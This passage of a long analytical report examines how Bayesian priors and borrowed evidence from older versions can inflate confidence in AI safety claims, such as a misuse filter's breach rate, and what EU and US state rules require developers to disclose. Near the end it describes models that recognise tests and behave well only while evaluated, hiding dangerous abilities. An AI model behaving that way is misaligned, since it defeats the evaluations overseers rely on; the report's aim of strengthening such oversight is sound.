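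The calculations also assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed. For the filter, that would allow for an attacker who gets through once and then reuses the same method.

### Conservative about what?

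A prior that is worst for one question may be too optimistic for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that people overlook this. For the filter after only 100 clean attempts, with θ = 0.9, the prior that is worst for the claim puts the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected breach rate of 1.8 in 10,000. Another prior that fits the same belief puts that 10% at 1 in 100, which gives an expected rate of 4.9 in 10,000. A developer that used the first figure to plan for successful attacks, and called it conservative, would underestimate them by more than half. Developers that use the word "conservative" in a submission should always state which quantity the word refers to.

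### What the UK nuclear regulator expects of software

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors on such claims in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). ONR's safety principles describe statistical testing as "highly recommended" for demonstrating the numerical reliability of these systems. ONR expects about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. A best estimate for use in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), at 50% confidence, takes about 7,000 such tests.

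Both figures follow from the conventional calculation, which gives no credit for a favourable prior. ONR also sets demanding conditions for the tests:

- The tests should be a random selection of realistic demands, in proportion to how often each kind occurs.
- Every test should start with the system in the same state, so that no result affects another.
- The tested configuration should match the one in use.

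The method is unsuitable for systems that run continuously. If a test reveals a failure, the developer has to correct it and retest the revised version. The misuse filter would have difficulty meeting the first condition, because nobody knows in advance how often attackers will try each technique.

Good design and development still count, but as separate parts of the safety case. ONR expects the case for software to rest mainly on evidence of excellent production and on independent checks, with statistics in support. Nuclear regulators also share a common position, hosted by ONR, that a safety assessment of software cannot rely only on verifying and testing the finished code. An applicant using conservative Bayesian inference would turn some of the evidence about design and development into θ. With θ = 0.9 and a goal of one failure in 100,000 demands, the number of tests would fall from 46,000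 to about 26,600.

ONR would have good reason to object to that θ. It considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best claim anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, and the applicant would start with 90% confidence in a figure ten times better. In particular circumstances, ONR may accept a lower best estimate for a PRA, at 50% confidence. But a θ of 0.5 would raise the requirement to about 51,000 tests, so the method would save no tests. In a footnote about combining two software systems, ONR cites a paper by Littlewood and Povyakalo on conservative bounds, but it describes the question as still open.

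### Where θ comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating θ from history. The assessor would find similar systems that passed similar checks, count how many later proved as good as intended, and then lower the estimate to allow for doubts about the data. They also suggest that failure-free simulation could raise the estimate.

For the misuse filter, this would take a long record. Under a flat prior, if eight earlier filters had all met the goal, the estimated probability that the new one does too would be 90%. But confirming at 95% confidence that one filter lets through at most 1 in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a breach, or about 240,000 for all eight. These attempts could come from real use if the developer could reliably detect breaches. The eight filters would also have to be exchangeable with the new one.

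Conservative Bayesian inference is still easier to review than an ordinary informative prior. A reviewer may have no opinion about a Beta(1, 4000) prior, but can ask the developer's engineers whether, before the test, they would have bet at nearly eight to one that fewer than 1 attack in 10,000 would succeed.

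## What frontier AI developers must disclose about risk estimates

Reviewers can require the filter's engineers to disclose their prior only if someone has the authority to demand it. The FDA and NRC can withhold permission until they get an answer. Frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, and the law requires them to describe how they decided.

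As of late 2026, the most detailed disclosure requirements are in the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, and in state laws in California, New York and Illinois. None of these requirements mentions prior distributions. The Code comes closest, because developers who sign it must justify their risk estimates to a regulator that sees the unredacted report.

### Risk estimates under the EU Code

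The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the model. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways.

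The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to model how each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, could lead to harm, and then to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. Both steps require methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice.

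Developers can give the estimate in almost any form, including a probability distribution, a numerical band or a single word such as "moderate". A developer that uses a single word does not have to produce a posterior, so nobody is likely to ask about its prior.

If attackers make 1,000 attempts to get past the misuse filter in its first year, the estimated chance that at least one succeeds depends heavily on the prior.

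| Prior used before the clean test | Chance of at least one breach in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|
| Developer's prior, Beta(1, 4000) | 17% |
| Flat prior | 50% |
| Old attempts with the contractor's results | 60% |

If the developer's risk matrix calls anything below 20% "unlikely" and anything from 20% to 70% "possible", the first row is "unlikely" and the other two are "possible". The developer could report "unlikely" in a format the Code explicitly allows, and the reader would not know that the rating depended on the old attempts.

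A developer's decision to release a model might not depend on the risk estimate. Developers must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and can also include risk estimates. A tier based on capabilities still depends on a judgement that models below it are safe enough. The developer must justify that judgement, but does not have to give a probability.

### Assumptions, uncertainty and safety margins

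The Code's clearest requirement to disclose assumptions applies to forecasts. Developers must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and other people's forecasts. They must provide justifications for the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". If the same words applied to risk estimates, the filter's developer would clearly have to disclose its prior.

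Developers disclose risk estimates mainly in the Safety and Security Model Report, which they submit to the Commission's AI Office. The report must explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. The filter's prior rests on a different kind of assumption, that an attempt on the old version provides as much evidence as one on the new version.

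A broader phrase may cover priors. The Model Report must describe the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them", including a justification of the risks and the estimates. According to the glossary, a list introduced by "including" is a minimum. A prior that raises the probability of a claim from 63% to 99.3% is surely relevant to understanding the result. The AI Office would have a good argument for demanding its disclosure, but only if it knew that the developer had used a prior.

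Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A tipping-point analysis would meet this requirement well. The filter's developer could write that its case fails if each old attempt is worth less than half as much evidence as a new one, or if two of the old attempts recorded as blocked had succeeded. However, most of the Code's examples of reasons to update a report are later events, such as new capabilities or a serious incident. A developer could list only such events and leave out the weak points in its original calculation.

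Developers must also account for uncertainty by applying a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for possible errors in the assessment, including testers' failure to bring out everything the model can do, and for people getting around the safeguards. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, which is a sensible check on any prior built from the developer's own record.

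But a strong enough prior can offset a safety margin. Suppose the filter's developer adopts a margin of two, so it must show a breach rate below 1 in 2,000 to claim one below 1 in 1,000. With its existing prior, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 is 91.8%, short of the 95% it needs, so the claim fails. Adding another 990 clean attempts from the old filter to the prior would raise the probability to 95% without any new tests. A developer that reports a safety margin should therefore report the weight of its prior beside it.

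### What the AI Office sees

The Code has stronger disclosure requirements for evidence. The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and describe how testers ran and scored each evaluation. This should lead the developer to disclose the contractor's five breaches, because a developer that counts 3,999 attempts on the old filter as evidence could hardly argue that another 1,000 attempts on the same filter are irrelevant.

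Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples can show a reviewer what the testers tried, but they are almost useless for checking a record of rare failures. If two successful attacks were misclassified among the 3,999 old attempts, five random samples would have about a 0.25% chance of including at least one of them. The AI Office would need about 3,100 samples for a 95% chance, so it would do better to ask for the whole log.

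A developer must normally have outside evaluators test the model as well. It can go without them if an early search finds no qualified ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Model Report includes any available reports from these evaluators, subject to confidentiality. Their task is to evaluate the model, so they could run a second test of the filter without seeing how the developer combined its own test with older data.

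The timing is less favourable to the reviewer than at FDA, which wants to discuss a prior before the trial. The developer first sends the AI Office its general framework, which contains the criteria for accepting risks, within five business days of confirming it. The Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided the developer sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the underlying analysis.

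A developer could thus commit to a 95% criterion in its framework and choose the prior after the test. However, the Code requires the developer to keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment, and its reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art method, so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. Dated records of the choice of prior would help show whether the developer made it before the test.

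The public sees much less. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A published summary needs to describe the results and safeguards only at a high level.

Whether the AI Office uses its access will depend partly on its staff. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter said they had assumed these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. With so few providers, a couple of statisticians could question them all about their priors.

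### Borrowing safety from an earlier model

The Code has its own form of borrowing, although it does not use the word. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
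- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially.

The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. It must justify the comparison in its Model Report and leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

This resembles φ, which in Zhao and colleagues' method is the probability that a new version is no worse than the old one. Under the Code, the filter's developer would have to argue that the new filter is no worse, but would not have to say how sure it was. Once the conditions are met, the old model's assessment, even if only partly relevant to the new model, excuses the developer from outside testing as fully as if the two models were identical.

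The reference model may have had little scrutiny. A model on the market before the Code's publication can qualify without the Code's full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. A reviewer should ask what evidence supports the reference model, because any mistake about its risks carries over to every model compared with it.

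### Summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is much less demanding. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they set risk thresholds, apply safeguards and use third parties. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

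A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law does not specify how probable such an incident has to be or require an assessment to include a probability. The summaries do not have to give assumptions or uncertainties. A developer can describe its approach to third-party assessment without promising to use any.

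In the EU, the regulator sees far more than the public does. California law gives the state no routine access to the assessments behind the summaries that developers publish for models on the market. For models used internally, however, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, but they could still omit the prior without breaking any rule about their contents.

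The provision most likely to affect priors bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the filter's developer announces that "testing shows a 99.3% probability" that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed. The announcement credits testing for this confidence, but much of it came from the prior. Omitting the contractor's breaches would make the announcement more misleading.

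A developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Documenting a prior chosen before the test would help establish that defence, so the ban gives a careful developer some reason to write down its prior, even though no provision requires it. The ban is less effective against a developer that avoids numbers, because a claim of "low risk" is harder to prove misleading than a numerical estimate.

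Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The filter's developer might reasonably withhold the techniques its testers tried, since attackers could use them, but it would be hard to justify withholding the two parameters of a beta distribution on the same grounds.

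New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments she signed in March 2026 align the law closely with California's. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

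The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same published summaries as California's law and also keeps assessments of internal use confidential. It has the same ban on misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. The New York wording might lead to longer frameworks, but it does not apply to the calculation behind a particular estimate.

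New York may matter more later because the amendments give its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department already supervises insurers, whose reserves depend on estimates of rare and expensive losses, so its staff would be familiar with questions about prior assumptions. Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement containing whatever information the department's new AI office requires. But the Act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, which suggests that legislators had a register of companies in mind.

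### The audit in Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside review. Its governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year.

Lawyers describe this duty differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first requirement for independent "safety audits" of frontier models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a "compliance audit" with no equivalent in California or New York. "Compliance audit" is more accurate, at least for the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed Act. That version requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied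 with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It does not require the auditor to recalculate a risk estimate or judge whether a prior was reasonable.

The auditor may still discover the prior indirectly. The section of the bill being audited also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so checking compliance with it includes checking the company's public claims. The auditor also has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. An auditor who read "99.3%" in a transparency report could ask for the calculation and find the 3,999 old attempts.

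To protect the auditor's independence, the bill bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can forbid it to copy or remove documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted version, so under this text the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything.

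Developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easy to collect the same figure from every developer, but it would help verify the filter's 99.3% only if the summary also gave the prior.

| Item | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Required for expected use and for forecasts of risk tiers | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
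| Uncertainty | Required as part of the safety margin | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Evidence | All relevant evaluation results, with samples | Summary of assessments and results | Summary of assessments and results | Summary of assessments and results |
| Outside review | Evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Developer states how far third parties took part | Developer states how far third parties took part | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
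| Who sees more than the public | AI Office, normally without redactions | State, for internal use only, in summary | State, for internal use only, in summary | State, for internal use, in summary; auditor, without redactions |
| Possible route to the prior | "Any information relevant to understanding" the results | Ban on misleading statements | Ban on misleading statements; future rules | Ban on misleading statements, which the auditor can check |

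### Company policies and risk reports

These laws leave much of the detail to the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that developers' existing safety frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The three state laws in turn require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework to disclose the prior behind every quantitative risk claim, failing to do so would break the law. This would require no new legislation, but a company has little reason to take on a duty that its competitors don't share.

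Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment, originally defined capability levels and the safeguards that each would require. GovAI describes its aim as keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Testers decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but Anthropic made the judgement about acceptable risk when it set the thresholds.

Version 3, released in February 2026, added Risk Reports. In the first one, Anthropic aims to evaluate "the degree to which" its systems pose catastrophic risk in several categories, given what it knows about their capabilities and its safeguards. Judging that degree requires combining test results with beliefs about attackers, safeguards and the model's behaviour outside the tests. These beliefs serve as a prior even when nobody writes them as a distribution.

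Some of the supporting material is private. The first report is about 100 pages long, and its table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate sections on the contents of Risk Reports, redactions, and external review, including what access reviewers get.

External reviewers could ask about assumptions that the public can't see. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has had the power to request an external review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This gives someone other than management a say in who checks the reasoning. This arrangement is still weaker than FDA review, where the agency's own staff examine the application and the company has no part in choosing them.

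Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report illustrates how judgement enters before anyone estimates a risk. It covers Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic planned to use only internally and described as "somewhat more capable" than its earlier Mythos 5. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the report, compares two measures of the model. On the AECI, a capability index, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored much higher than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%.

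The commentary's guess is that the index is too low, because Anthropic may have left out general skills that an internal research model doesn't need, and that the model is several releases ahead for internal purposes. This may well be right, but it depends on a belief about why the two measures differ. A risk assessment that relied on the substitution test would start from a much more capable model than one that relied on the index, which puts the model one month ahead. A developer that chooses between the two measures in a risk report should state its choice and give the result under the other measure, as it would with two defensible priors.

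Safety cases could make such choices easier to find, but they might not produce a probability. Barrett and colleagues, for example, had trouble putting numbers on their confidence. A developer that reports only that a risk is "low" has no beta parameters to disclose, but it can still say which judgements the grade depends on, who made them, and whether they made them before or after seeing the test results.

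## Applying the disclosure items to an AI safety case

An AI developer can show how much its prior contributed to a result by using the disclosure items that FDA recommends for drug trials. These items need few changes to fit an AI safety case, although no regulator appears to require them from AI developers. They belong beside the argument's leaf nodes, which are the claims that rest directly on evidence, such as the misuse filter's breach rate. Barrett and colleagues assess confidence in these claims as a probability.

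Others have proposed parts of this. The closest is Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which offers a reporting template for tests in which attackers found nothing. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) presents a Bayesian method for scoring language models that uses a flat prior, and warns that priors from past runs or experts "must be chosen and reported carefully". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

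Nearly all of the 22 rows in Kaur's template describe the test. One row is for the prior odds that the system is unsafe, but it doesn't cover where those odds came from, which evidence the developer left out, or what result other odds would have given. FDA's items cover these three points.

### Sources and exclusions

For this item, the developer would list every test of the filter and its earlier versions, with the date, version, testers, number of attempts and number of breaches. It would mark which tests went into the prior and give a reason for each exclusion. The filter's list has two old entries: the developer's own 3,999 attempts with no breach, and the contractor's 1,000 attempts with five.

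The old and new tests should also count breaches in the same way. If the old testers ignored partial answers and the new ones count them, the old record will show fewer breaches than it would under the new rule. FDA suggests reanalysing old data with the method planned for the new trial, though it warns that this can overfit to lucky results. A developer that kept its transcripts could rescore them under the new rule, ideally with graders who don't know which version produced each one.

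The contractor's entry matters more than any later choice. If the contractor's results belong in the prior at full weight along with the developer's own, supporting the claim takes about 5,500 clean attempts on the new filter, compared with 2,994 under the flat prior with no old data. The developer would then be better off arguing that none of the old evidence applies.

### The prior's weight, and the filter's final result

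The developer would report the prior's effective sample size (ESS), the formula used to calculate it, and the prior probability of the claim. For the original prior, the ESS is 4,001 attempts by the simple count, and the prior probability of the claim is 98.2%.

Kaur uses "effective sample size" for something else, the number of independent attempts that the test data are worth. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a filter that blocks one of them will probably block the rest. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, the usual correction is:

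effective attempts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the count is divided by 1.9, so the 1,000 new attempts count as about 526 and the 3,999 old ones as about 2,105. Under the original prior, the probability of the claim then falls from 99.3% to about 93%, and the claim fails. Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact figure. But a developer that reports the prior's ESS without the correlation omits information that could reverse the verdict.

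If the reviewer treats FDA's 2010 marker as a firm rule, the prior's ESS can't exceed the number of new attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the strongest prior allowed is Beta(1, 999). If we again ignore the correlation, the probability that the claim is true reaches only about 86%, so the test as run can't support the claim, however good the old data are.

Another 498 attempts without a breach would be enough. The developer could then use Beta(1, 1497), in which each old attempt counts for 0.374 of a new one, and the claim would just reach 95%. The table gives this plan and some alternatives. In every row the developer passes only if no attempt succeeds.

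| New attempts | Least weight per old attempt | Prior probability of the claim | Filter at the limit passes | Filter at 1 in 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (breaks the rule) | 0.499 | 86% | 37% | 78% |
| 1,498 | 0.374 | 78% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 0.249 | 63% | 14% | 61% |
| 2,500 | 0.124 | 39% | 8% | 54% |
| 2,994 | 0 | 0.1% | 5% | 47% |

Using the old record can cut the developer's testing by about half, but 22% of borderline filters would then pass instead of 5%. I expect most arguments to be about the middle rows. At 2,000 attempts, the developer only has to defend counting four old attempts as one new one, which is much easier than defending the figure of 0.374.

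The developer can add the 498 attempts after seeing no breaches in the first 1,000, because a single breach at any stage fails the claim. It cannot keep testing after a breach until the numbers improve, because that would give a borderline filter extra chances to pass.

Kaur's row for prior odds would have exposed the problem with the original prior. In the template, a clean test must multiply the odds of danger by no more than 1/(L × O), where O is the prior odds of danger and L is how many times worse a wrong release is than a needless delay. A 95% criterion corresponds to L = 19, and the original prior put the odds at about 1 to 54, so the limit is 54/19, or about 2.8. Because that is above one, the original prior met the criterion without any test.

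### Alternative priors and conflict

The sensitivity table for the plan with 1,498 attempts would be uncomfortable reading. After a clean test, the claim reaches 95.0% with the planned prior and about:

- 92% with Jeffreys' prior
- 89% with the sceptical prior that starts at even odds
- 78% with the flat prior
- 68% if the contractor's attempts enter at the same weight as the developer's.

Only the planned prior passes, and it passes with no margin because the developer chose the smallest test that would be enough. A submission should say this in words, because a reader who sees "95%" will otherwise assume there is some margin.

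A conflict check on the number of breaches would again add nothing to the verdict. Under the Beta(1, 1497) prior, the check flags a conflict only at five or more breaches, but a single breach is enough for the claim to fail.

The developer could offer a more useful check by grading how far each attack got instead of only counting breaches. Testers could record, for example, whether the filter blocked the request outright, nearly allowed it or let through part of an answer, and compare the old and new versions on that scale. Near misses are more common than breaches, so a change between versions would show up sooner. The developer could also compare results for each attack technique, since an unchanged total can hide a new weakness.

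### Code, logs and versions

The filter's posterior takes one line of code to compute, but the test is harder to reproduce, so the AI counterpart of FDA's "software and version" item has to cover more. It includes the exact version of the filter and the model behind it, the testers' tools and computing budget, the scoring rule, and the full log of attempts. If another AI model scored the attempts, the developer should name it and report how many breaches it misses on a sample that people have checked. If it misses one breach in five, 1,000 attempts with no recorded breach provide about as much evidence as 800 scored without error.

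### A network attack attempted ten times

Most tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer runs than the filter's test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had completed it in three of ten.

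Suppose someone claimed (AISI did not) that the newer checkpoint completes this attack less than half the time. The earlier checkpoint's results are an obvious source for a prior, and whether the analysis supports the claim depends almost entirely on how much weight those results are given.

| Weight on the earlier checkpoint's ten runs | Estimated completion rate | Probability that the rate is below half |
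|---|---|---|
| None (flat prior) | 58% | 27% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |
| Full | 45% | 67% |

Ten old runs move the claim from probably false to probably true. The limit on borrowing hardly helps, because the old runs don't outnumber the new ones. The conflict check doesn't help either, because after three successes in ten, a result of six or more has a probability of about 14%, well above the level that would flag a conflict. With so few runs, the reviewer has to see the result without borrowing, because no summary of the prior's weight will show how much the result depended on the prior.

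Claims that a model can't do something are just as sensitive to the prior. If a model fails all ten attempts, the flat prior gives only a 69% probability that it succeeds less than one time in ten. Reaching a 95% threshold takes 28 straight failures with the flat prior, or ten failures with a prior worth 20 runs. Those 20 runs could easily come from earlier models, and all of them would be failures if those models were weaker.

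AISI's newest result shows how a forecast can go wrong. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder range with no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

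Suppose the older model had failed ten runs and an analyst carried them over at full weight. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the estimated success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra would be 54%, compared with 93% under the flat prior. The conflict check would catch the problem this time, because the prior based on the old runs puts the probability of such a result at less than one in a million. An analyst who borrowed from GPT-6 Astra instead would have estimated 96%. Both sources are earlier models from the same company, and the developer's choice between them would have determined whether the estimate was 54% or 96%.

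More runs would be the better remedy, and they aren't very expensive. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, so 28 runs would cost around $4,700 at that price. But repeated runs on one range only show how a model does on that range, and building the range took five months. Similarly, Kaur counts a whole campaign by a skilled, adaptive attacker as one trial, even if it contains a hundred probes. A developer should state what it counted as a trial, or readers may mistake twelve runs against one network for evidence about twelve networks.

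### Claims that multiply several estimates

Decision-makers want to know the harm, so a safety case seldom stops at a breach rate or a completion rate. Estimating harm requires several more quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Experts supply most of the values as ranges, and a simulation samples from those ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total risk.

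Readers can learn little about such a total from the ESS of one factor. In an invented case with four independent factors, the developer has measured only the breach rate. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of those logarithms.

| Factor | Basis | Standard deviation (log10 units) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate of the filter | Measured | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
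| Attempts per year | Judgement | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Chance that a breach leads to an attack | Judgement | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Damage per attack | Judgement | 0.7 | 0.49 | 49% |

Judgement accounts for 99% of the variance in the final number. The developer could truthfully report that a prior has almost no influence on its breach rate and still mislead readers about the final number. Even a perfect measurement of the breach rate would only reduce the total standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.995, and the 90% range would still run from about 1/44 of the median to 44 times the median.

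The FDA asks applicants to describe any "induced priors", the priors that their assumptions imply for a quantity calculated from several others. For an AI developer, that means showing the distribution of the final risk before the new test results are included, each factor's share of the variance, and who estimated each factor.

Variance shares don't show where the estimate is centred, so the developer has to disclose that separately. If the experts halve their central estimates for all three judged factors, the median risk falls eightfold but every number in the table stays the same. Suppose the median damage is $1 million a year and the acceptable limit is $10 million. The chance of exceeding the limit is then about 16%. If each of the three estimates had been twice as high, the chance would be 46%.

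The mean is even more sensitive. With this much spread, the mean damage is about 14 times the median, or $14 million, which is over the limit. If the expert on damage became more confident without any new data and narrowed the standard deviation from 0.7 to 0.3, the mean would drop to about $4.9 million and the risk would look acceptable.

These shifts are easy to make without noticing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, in each of which the attacker must succeed at every step. If an attack has ten independent steps, lowering the success probability of each from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the overall probability from 35% to 11%. The paper's modellers started from historical data and typically accepted the changes that a cybersecurity expert suggested. This approach is sensible, but a safety case that uses it should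 record each value before and after the expert's change, so that a reviewer can see whether most of the changes went in one direction.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that high confidence in a top-level claim is hard to reach, but believe that ranges and simulation make it possible. I'm less sure, because although simulation correctly carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total, the confidence in the result still comes from the experts.

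### Testers are not attackers

The most basic objection to this approach is that a drug trial samples patients, while a red-team test samples the prompts its testers thought of. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another unless something links the two. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with real user queries and found that prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers.

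AISI's range has gaps of the same kind. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including that the range had no human defenders or cloud services. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. On the other hand, better tools or a human partner could have made the models more effective.

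This objection is serious, but it applies to any use of the test, with or without a prior. Disclosure at least makes the developer state how it assumes testers' success rate relates to that of real attackers. If real attackers succeed twice as often as testers, the claim holds only if the testers' breach rate is below 1 in 2,000. Under the plan with 1,498 attempts, the probability of that is 78%, compared with 95% if the two rates are equal. The developer should report the 78% figure and, if it thinks the factor is closer to one than to two, explain why.

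### Evidence from older models

Borrowing works well for many medical devices because they act physically and locally. The FDA notes that results from previous generations can sometimes predict a device's effects when the changes are minor. AI developers can't rely on earlier results as easily. The two Mythos checkpoints belonged to the same model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not help predict its successors' behavior.

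Attackers also change, even when the filter stays the same, so data from old attempts on it become outdated. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models beat that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, an attacker's AI assistant can handle tasks almost six times as long after a year.

Analysts can still borrow from older evidence, but this is a reason to date every source, discount old ones heavily, and test the new version before relying on the old one's record. An analyst who had relied on the older model's failure record and skipped the new test would have missed the conflict.

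### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. When the safeguard is the model's own refusal to help, a thousand refusals in testing might show only that the model detected the test each time.

The developer can quantify this. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before the test, that the model would behave perfectly in testing but breach the limit in real use. Such a model would be certain to pass the test, so a clean result is no evidence against this possibility. Even if the generous original prior is applied to the remaining 95%, the probability of the claim after 1,000 clean attempts falls from 99.3% to about 93%, and the claim fails. It passes only if the initial chance of such a model was below about 3.5%.

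More attempts of the same kind won't lower the chance that the model is hiding a dangerous ability during testing. The developer needs different evidence, such as tests that the model can't distinguish from normal use. Kaur suggests using a positive control, which means measuring how often the testing procedure finds the ability in a reference model known to have it. That would help to show how good the testers are, but if the reference model doesn't hide its abilities, the result would overstate how well the procedure works on a model that does. The submission should therefore state the chance that the model is hiding the ability as a separate item and give a reason for the number.

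### False precision and the retreat from numbers

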